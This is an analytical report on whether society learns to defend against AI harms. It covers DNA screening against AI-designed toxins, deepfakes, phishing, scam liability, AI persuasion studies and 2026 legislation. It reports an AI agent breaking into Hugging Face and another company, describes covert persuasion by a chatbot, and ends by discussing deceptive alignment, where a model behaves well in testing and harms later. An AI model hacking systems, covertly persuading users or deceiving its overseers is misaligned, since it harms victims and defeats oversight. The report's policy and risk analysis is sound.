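While preparing for an October 2023 workshop, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the Nobel laureate David Baker used AI to redesign a known toxin. They submitted the new sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper. At the workshop, the US National Security Council's lead official for biosecurity advised them not to circulate their paper.

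In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that freely available design tools could produce thousands of variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening software didn't reliably detect. The researchers kept the details private and worked with the software's makers to develop patches. The patched software detected most of the variants that were most likely to work, and it was in use by the time the full study appeared in *Science*, two years after the workshop.

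The danger was smaller than the first result might suggest. The study relied on computer predictions of whether a redesigned protein would still work, and later laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggested that current tools may be unable to produce one that both works and gets past the patched software. Toxins also don't spread from person to person. A virus would have to do many things at once to cause a pandemic, and Chan and colleagues say that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments.

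However, the patch may not last. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the patched software again in July and concluded that it works against widely used design tools. But it still looks for resemblance to known threats, so it would fail if AI learned to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening for what a protein does instead of what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use. Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a way to make suppliers more confident about what they ship. The watermark can help suppliers recognise designs from cooperative toolmakers, but an attacker could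 use a tool that doesn't add one. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, even as advances in protein design gradually weaken it.

### Successful adaptation or good luck?

The repair is an encouraging example of adaptation. Researchers found a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, and competing companies cooperated to fix it without restricting AI tools with many medical uses. Because a few software makers supply much of the industry, a small number of patches could protect many DNA companies. The researchers still share their most sensitive data only with people approved by an independent biosecurity organisation.

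But nobody had been responsible for looking for the weakness. A few scientists found it through something they tried before a workshop, using design tools that other people could already download. There was effectively no adaptation buffer, and some of the exposure must have come before the discovery. If a hostile group had found the weakness first, it would have kept quiet, and the DNA companies probably wouldn't have noticed, because a dangerous order that passes screening looks like any other order.

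The episode therefore supports only part of the adaptation argument. It shows that a small, cooperative industry can fix a problem once somebody points it out. But researchers who happened to be friendly anticipated this problem before it caused any harm, so the episode isn't evidence that society learns from small harms.

The new US policy could make that kind of foresight routine, because NIST is supposed to attack the screening software to find its weaknesses. This may turn out to be the most valuable provision, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

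Other defences don't depend on recognising a threat in advance. Masks and spare hospital beds help against engineered viruses as well as natural ones, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine shorten the wait for protection. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, and sees DNA screening as only one measure among many. The US government seems to be moving in this direction. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving its biosecurity work because of fears about AI, years after slashing the departments involved.

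## Have people learned to resist AI-made fraud, fakes and persuasion?

Biological attacks are so rare that hardly anyone can learn from experience of them, but criminals try to deceive millions of people every year, increasingly with AI-written messages, cloned voices and faked videos. If experience teaches people to defend themselves, the effect should appear first in fraud. So far, individuals seem to have learned little, but engineers have built better filters, and banks have become better at stopping some scams, particularly since British rules made them pay for scams they failed to stop.

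### Can people spot a fake?

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or text made with AI. *As good as chance* pools 56 papers in which 86,155 people tried to tell deepfakes from real material. They did no better than chance on audio, images, text or video. They were right about audio 62 per cent of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 38 to 83 per cent, so they may have been guessing. The published version, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, reached the same overall result. The researchers last searched for studies in October 2024, so these results don't cover the newest fakes.

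*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found mixed results from training people to spot fakes. It also lists familiarity with the person shown among the things that affect performance. Someone might notice an odd phrase in a fake of their sister's voice, but few people would recognize the voice of anyone in their bank's fraud department. Seeing many fakes teaches people little unless they find out which ones fooled them, and outside an experiment they often don't.

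Even a real ability to tell fake calls from genuine ones by ear would be of limited use, because most calls are genuine. If 1 call in 100 is fake, and people judge both kinds correctly 62 per cent of the time, more than 98 per cent of the calls they suspect will be genuine. They would probably soon start ignoring their suspicions. Hanging up and ringing back on a number they already have is safer, because it works however good the fake is.

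### Training people to avoid phishing

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. For eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received about one such email a month. Most of those who clicked saw a training page, but a randomly chosen control group saw only an error message.

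On average, the groups that received training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. Those who had recently taken the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

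One reason is that people ignored the lessons. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway.

An attacker often needs only one employee to click. If 100 people receive an email and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of clicking, at least one almost certainly will. Reducing each person's chance to 8.3 per cent still leaves a better than 99.9 per cent chance that someone clicks. The trial didn't test AI-written emails, but AI could make it cheaper to write messages as tempting as the one about vacations.

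### How filters improved

Early spam filters relied mostly on the words in a message. If a word appears in 5 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of genuine mail, and half of all mail is spam, a message containing it has a 98 per cent chance of being spam. Spammers responded by misspelling the telltale words. Filter makers then added other evidence, such as the sender's past behaviour, where the links lead, and whether thousands of people have received the same message. Email providers also adopted checks that a message really comes from the domain it names, and in 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to support them.

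In 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. It wasn't, but Google now says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malicious software. However, Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study that found phishing was still the largest single source of successful break-ins, at 16 per cent, despite 20 years of work on filters.

AI weakens some of these defences. It removes the bad grammar that used to give scams away, and it can write a different message for each victim, so a filter can't just look for copies. But good writing doesn't give a new sender a trustworthy history or make a malicious link safe. AI-written phishing should therefore be less of a problem for a filter that uses many kinds of evidence than for a human reader. This conclusion rests mostly on how filters work, because email companies publish little about how many AI-written attacks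 get through.

The hospital trial accidentally provided a small comparison between training and email filtering. Staff had to set Microsoft's email filter to let the fake phishing messages through. Ho and colleagues report that in two of the months the settings were wrong for one group of employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all the messages. Training had prevented only a small fraction of clicks. The test was probably easy for the filter, since the messages came from a commercial training service and a criminal would have tried harder to avoid detection.

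### Making banks pay

British banks distinguish unauthorised payment fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5 per cent to £703 million, although the number of cases rose by 11 per cent. One-time passcodes helped to reduce the average loss per case, even though criminals often persuade people to reveal the codes.

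Authorised fraud is harder to stop because the customer wants the payment to go through. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and recipient's banks each paying half. Before that, the recipient's bank had little financial reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Britain was the only country with such a requirement.

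Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the value of the scams covered by the rules was about 21 per cent lower in the rules' first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The largest falls were at the firms that had previously had the most fraud. The extra controls and administration cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year.

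Consumers don't seem to have caused the improvement. Only 24 per cent had heard of the policy, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in their behaviour had affected fraud. This is also some evidence against the objection that people will be careless if they expect a refund. Payment Systems Regulator data show that firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had taken too little care (PSR 2026).

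But the rules applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no control group. Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. UK Finance's figures show authorised losses rising by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576 million. Much of the disagreement is about how scams are dated. Frontier Economics counted them in the month they happened, while UK Finance counts them when a bank closes the claim. The victim of an investment scam may take years to notice it. The evaluators say the two sets of figures agree once they use the same dates and leave out investment scams. UK Finance (2026) replied that counting by the date of the payment gives an incomplete picture. That is fair, because investment scams are the largest category and nobody yet knows how many began after the rules changed.

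### Criminals adapt too

The kinds of scam that succeed have changed as controls have improved. In some authorised scams, the victim means to pay a real organisation and the criminal diverts the money, for example by posing as a solicitor or a company's chief executive. The share of authorised losses from these scams fell from more than half in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025, or about £139 million, even though cloned voices and well-written emails should help criminals carry them out. British banks now check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the recipient's account, so even a perfect imitation of a solicitor may fail when the customer tries to pay.

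The check doesn't help a victim who wants to pay the criminal. Losses from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025 to £437 million, with record losses for each type. Two-thirds of authorised scams begin online, and UK Finance wants technology companies to share the cost. The banks have an interest in that proposal, but the logic is the same as for making the recipient's bank pay, because a social media company can remove a fraudulent advert before anyone sees it.

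American losses have grown much faster than British ones. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that people reported $20.9 billion of online crime losses to the FBI in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The figure for 2020 was about $4.2 billion. Britain's total for payment fraud rose by only 6 per cent between 2020 and 2025, a fall after inflation. The two countries count different things, so this comparison doesn't prove that British defences are better. The American figures also leave out crimes not reported to the FBI, as CyberScoop notes.

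We also can't tell from the totals how much of the damage is due to AI. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its 2025 report, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4 per cent of all losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The true share could be much higher, because a victim who can't recognise a cloned voice won't report one. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* says the FBI warned that the figures might be too low.

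### Telephone calls and intimate images

Telephone companies have dealt with one part of the problem, callers who display somebody else's number. Since 2021, US regulators have required large carriers to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks, so that the receiving company can check the number. Older equipment can't carry the signature, and a valid signature doesn't show that the caller is honest. British mobile networks now also send banks live warnings of possible scams, which may let a bank stop a payment that its customer is determined to make.

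Institutions can move quickly when an existing law already covers the problem. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the US communications regulator ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls applied to AI-generated voices. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

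A new law took much longer. People have used AI to make fake pornography of real women since at least 2017, but Congress didn't pass the Take It Down Act until 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, real or AI-made, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Better detection by the public would not have solved this problem, because a fake can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. The removal rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

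### Can AI change people's minds?

Persuasion is harder to defend against than fraud because it can be honest, and people often have good reasons to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with a person or an AI model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policies, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

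The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI didn't close the gap. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Under those limits it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants could barely tell whether the claims were true. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

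In another experiment, canvassers and AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The average donation was about 7p higher after a conversation with a canvasser than after a neutral conversation, and 21p higher after one with AI. These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They don't refute it, because giving a few pence to charity is barely against a person's interest.

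Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 12.9-point shift in opinion caused by AI persuasion had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But people also forget true arguments, so this fading isn't evidence that they had learned to resist persuasion.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from zero. In a separate group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

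The covert chatbot had a smaller effect mostly because people saw less of the argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw the argument. Among those who did, the effect was still only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users did notice something, since they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

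However, people in the open conversation were far more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they changed their minds anyway. Warning labels may not help much either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which the label did not change how persuasive a message was, although most participants believed the label. But Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Reed Orchinik and David Rand which found that a brief lesson about AI gave some protection against political persuasion.

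The small effect of covert persuasion is reassuring about a company that secretly biases its chatbot, especially as outsiders can test the chatbot's answers for bias. It is much less reassuring about fraud, because the victim of a romance or investment scam may willingly talk to the criminal for weeks, in the kind of long, focused conversations that the covert chatbot didn't have.

### The elections of 2024

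Before 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections, many people predicted that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI.

AI fakes were a small part of the false material in circulation. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election uses of AI collected by *WIRED*. About half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, but the intelligence behind that decision mainly described coordinated promotion of one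 candidate on TikTok.

The forecasters seem to have misjudged the main obstacle, which was getting the attention of undecided voters and changing their minds. Better fakes did little to help with that. False pictures were already easy to make, and people who wanted to mislead voters could put a false caption on a real one. The tools have improved since. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but a campaign still has to get voters to talk to a model.

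The fear about the elections was therefore exaggerated, but the elections are poor evidence that people have adapted, because the deepfake experiments give no reason to think that voters had learned to recognise fakes. If the elections escaped harm because attackers had little use for fakes, society may be no better prepared when attackers find a use for them.

### Would the same defences work against larger harms?

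Fraud supports the argument that society will adapt where an organisation can see its losses, can reduce them and has to pay for them. Britain recorded more than four million cases of payment fraud in 2025, so a bank that changes its controls can find out within months whether the new ones work. Pandemics are too rare for anyone to improve defences against them in this way.

Defences against catastrophe also have to meet a higher standard than defences against fraud. Stopping 70 per cent of attempted fraud is useful because banks can refund most of what the criminals still take. DNA companies that stopped 70 per cent of orders for a pandemic virus would have failed, because refunds could not undo the harm. Making companies liable would also have less effect, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. A firm worth much less than a trillion dollars has too little reason to guard against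 a small chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage.

The evidence about individuals does apply to power companies and laboratories, because they employ people much like those at UC San Diego Health. A convincing message will probably fool at least one employee, so they need security that still holds after someone clicks, such as keeping the most important equipment off the office network.

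## When does experience produce defences, and when does it not?

British banks became better at stopping scams once they had to pay for them, and they had millions of cases a year to learn from. Few dangers offer such good conditions for learning. Past cases suggest that a society usually learns from harm when its failures are:

- frequent, so that people can soon tell whether a change has helped;
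- visible to people outside the organisation that caused them;
- attributable, meaning that somebody can trace them to a cause;
- survivable, so that there is a next time;
- costly to whoever could have prevented them.

This is a rule of thumb, and some of the cases don't fit it neatly.

### Aeroplanes, cars and the Flash Crash

In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them and put them back into service without knowing what had gone wrong. About two weeks later another broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until it split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal. Manufacturers changed how they designed cabins.

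Air crashes are hard to hide, the wreckage contains clues, and frightened passengers cost airlines money. Even the worst crash kills hundreds, not millions. But as crashes became rare, the industry had to learn from near misses, which are easier to ignore. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that over roughly the previous three years, helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times. The aviation regulator had this data but left the helicopter route open.

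Learning to make cars safer took much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in the early decades of motoring, people did not consider safety the manufacturers' responsibility. In 1966, after more than a million Americans had died on the roads, Congress gave federal officials the power to set safety standards for new cars. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 5.5 that year to 1.1 in 2019, though they had already fallen from about 24 in 1921, so the law was not the only cause. Society did learn, but only after as many deaths as a catastrophe would cause, and it could withstand them only because they came a few at a time.

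Regulators have been quicker with self-driving cars. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's permits within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival.

After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators acted before they understood the cause. On 6 May that year US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The market already had circuit breakers, introduced after the crash of 1987, but they halted trading only if the Dow Jones index fell by 10 per cent, and it had fallen about 9. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission approved new ones that paused trading in a single share if its price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. The official report on the causes came out at the end of September, and economists argued about it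 for years afterwards. Identifying the cause matters less when the remedy doesn't depend on it, and a pause in trading works whatever started the fall.

The damage was also unusually easy to undo, because the exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Even so, the exchanges had to revise a later version of the rule after it halted trading nearly 1,300 times one morning in August 2015.

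### Social media and pandemics

Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where learning has gone badly. People blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but their essay describes the research as inconclusive and contested. A teenager's depression can have many causes, and nearly all of that teenager's friends use the same apps, so researchers have hardly anyone to compare the teenager with. The companies also have little reason to change, since competition from TikTok pushed them to rely more on recommendations. Australia did not wait for researchers to agree before it barred under-16s from major platforms in December 2025, 19 years after Facebook opened to the general public.

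Pandemics are a mixed case. After a small outbreak of MERS, a disease related to covid-19, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law so that laboratories could use unapproved tests in an emergency. This allowed it to authorise a covid test in February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases.

Covid was far larger, but its lessons have lasted less well. In August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest covid vaccines. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a likely reason for such neglect in a 2009 study of American elections and natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. A politician who cuts preparation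 will probably have left office before the next pandemic, so someone else will have to deal with the consequences.

### The pacing problem

Even when people learn the right lesson, they may not write it into law in time, because rules tend to change more slowly than technology. This is called the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how the European Union scrambled after that release to modify the act to cover generative models. Its duties for the makers of these models did not apply until August 2025.

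Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, but they work poorly for AI because its risks are hard to determine before people use it. Liability comes after harm and requires a court to establish the cause. Resilience eases the pacing problem because preparing to limit damage doesn't require lawmakers to predict the next model correctly. But somebody has to pay for the preparation before the need is obvious, and voters in Healy and Malhotra's study didn't reward that spending.

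In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, says AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and proposes a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Verifiers could update their tests much faster than Congress can amend a law. But if developers choose and pay them, verifiers may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

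### Inventions that allow no practice

Learning from experience requires a first failure that people survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

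Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make a nuclear bomb. A government could hardly justify banning nuclear physics without revealing the secret, and scientists elsewhere would soon rediscover it. Nobody could confiscate all the glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.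 Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or something as bad, such as global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Attacks could happen even if very few people had such motives. If one person in ten million would use an easily made weapon of mass destruction, that would be about 800 people worldwide. If 1 per cent of them succeeded, there would be eight successful attacks.

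Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his account, a general defence would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some cases would have to be in place before the dangerous invention arrived. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody had produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warned that planning around very unlikely extremes may produce bad policy, much as extreme cases make bad law.

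Hanson's first point is a good answer to people who say the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, because a black ball would break the trend. But if no trend could count against Bostrom's hypothesis, the hypothesis is a poor basis for watching everyone all the time. Bostrom also makes narrower proposals that are much easier to defend. One is to have a small number of closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. This goes further than the screening rules the United States adopted in November 2026 but relies on the same checkpoint.

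### Would people heed a warning?

Some dangers give warning signs that people fail to act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

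Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks people stay put when they see smoke because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AI, because people will be able to dispute each sign of danger. Experts may not foresee the danger either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

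Grace (2021) doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. Grace argues that concern usually builds gradually, and that fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. One person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking up early.

The ozone layer is one of Grace's examples. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying ozone. Several countries then banned some uses of them. Littlewood writes in *Ozone* that scientists first reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985. Those countries had therefore acted on a warning, years before anyone saw the worst damage.

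But replacing CFCs in spray cans was fairly cheap. The treaty that limited production worldwide came in 1987, after the discovery of the ozone hole, and industry kept objecting even after governments signed it, according to the University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"*. This expensive measure followed visible damage, though a warning had been enough to bring about the easy ones. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. The most capable AI models also come from a few companies, but those companies have no comparable substitute to sell.

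Even a warning that everyone accepts may not produce a sensible response. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), wrote that even if people agreed about the risk from powerful AI, there was a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way". In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, but he lowered that estimate because of covid. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving misalignment, so the people best placed to solve it could make money without doing so. But he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments and small failures, so his pessimism is mostly about institutions.

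Covid is weaker evidence for this pessimism than it seems. Governments made serious mistakes, but they paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and the first arrived in less than a year. Governments were much better at funding a technical solution during the emergency than at preparing before it or staying prepared afterwards.

### What a quiet record proves

AI has not caused a catastrophe so far, and it is tempting to find this reassuring. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is either 1 per cent a year or 0.01 per cent a year, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. After three years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the higher figure is correct:

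0.5 × 0.99³ / (0.5 × 0.99³ + 0.5 × 0.9999³) ≈ 0.49.

Three quiet years have lowered it from 50 to about 49 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent would take about 220 quiet years.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the starting odds. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. But three quiet years multiply the odds of the higher risk by about 0.97, whatever odds a person starts with. A quiet record should therefore do little to change anyone's view, whether or not they were already worried.

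We can learn much more from smaller incidents. Suppose there were 100 serious but limited incidents for every catastrophe. We would expect about one such incident a year if the higher risk estimate were correct, and about one a century if the lower were. Three years without an incident would reduce the probability that the higher estimate is correct from 50 to about 5 per cent, while three incidents in that time would make it almost certain that the higher estimate is correct.

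The adaptation argument relies on catastrophes having smaller versions like these. There were many AI incidents in 2026, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe, or which are small versions of something worse. A black ball might have no small version. The record also comes from older models, so it is less informative about each new, more capable generation.

### How well does AI meet the conditions?

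Whether experience produces defences depends on the danger. Fraud meets most of the conditions. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 were frequent and visible enough to learn from, but much of the harm falls on the patients and customers of organisations that neglect their defences. A biological attack would probably be too rare to learn from and could be too large to contain. Military AI and the models that companies use only internally are mostly hidden from outsiders.

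Finding out who caused an AI incident can depend on whether the company responsible admits it. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company. The public relied largely on what the companies published and what journalists found out, whereas official investigators of an air crash can demand records from everyone involved.

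Information about ordinary misuse is also poor. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public list of failures, draws its cases from news reports, so it leaves out those that journalists miss or don't consider newsworthy.

Governments therefore have to decide with incomplete evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. As an example of acting too early, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a law that classes every decision as either fully automated or not, which would discourage companies from trying new forms of human oversight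 that fall in between.

Rules that generate evidence, such as mandatory incident reports, partly avoid the dilemma because they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. They would also make failures more visible and easier to attribute, though they wouldn't make rare disasters more frequent or survivable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices.

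### What legislatures did

California was one of those jurisdictions. Since January 2026 its law has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of the most advanced models.

Congress has been slower. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. On 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models before deployment. Two days later a bipartisan House group introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on part of the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,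 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the new bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised the seven weeks between draft and bill as fast for Congress on any subject. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had proposals for an AI "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a safety law, but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for voting on any of them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposing parties, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI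 panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Later that month, Nix (2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*) described growing pressure on lawmakers but little agreement about what to do.

By 4 December, none of the three serious bills on advanced AI had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Most measures in another of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months.

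The White House can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But a president can also undo such policies quickly, as Trump did in 2025 with the earlier rules on DNA screening.

The year's incidents seem to have changed what politicians are willing to propose. The summer's draft would have overridden state laws, whereas none of December's three bills would override stronger state laws. But this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to start again.

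## Would gradual use expose a dangerous AI system in time?

Laws may come late, but Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will catch most misaligned systems anyway, because nobody gives an important job to a system that has not already done minor jobs well.

### How early uses would filter out bad systems

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the paperclip maximiser, a famous thought experiment in which someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it takes over the world's resources to do so. They argue that a system would have to work reliably in less critical jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. For example, a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips if it took the command literally, and its owners would shut it down and redesign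 it.

Deceptive alignment is a harder case, because a deceptively aligned system behaves well during testing and early use, then does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for it, can examine a model's inner workings, and can use better AI to help detect it. Narayanan and Kapoor also count on the downstream defences against misuse to limit the damage.

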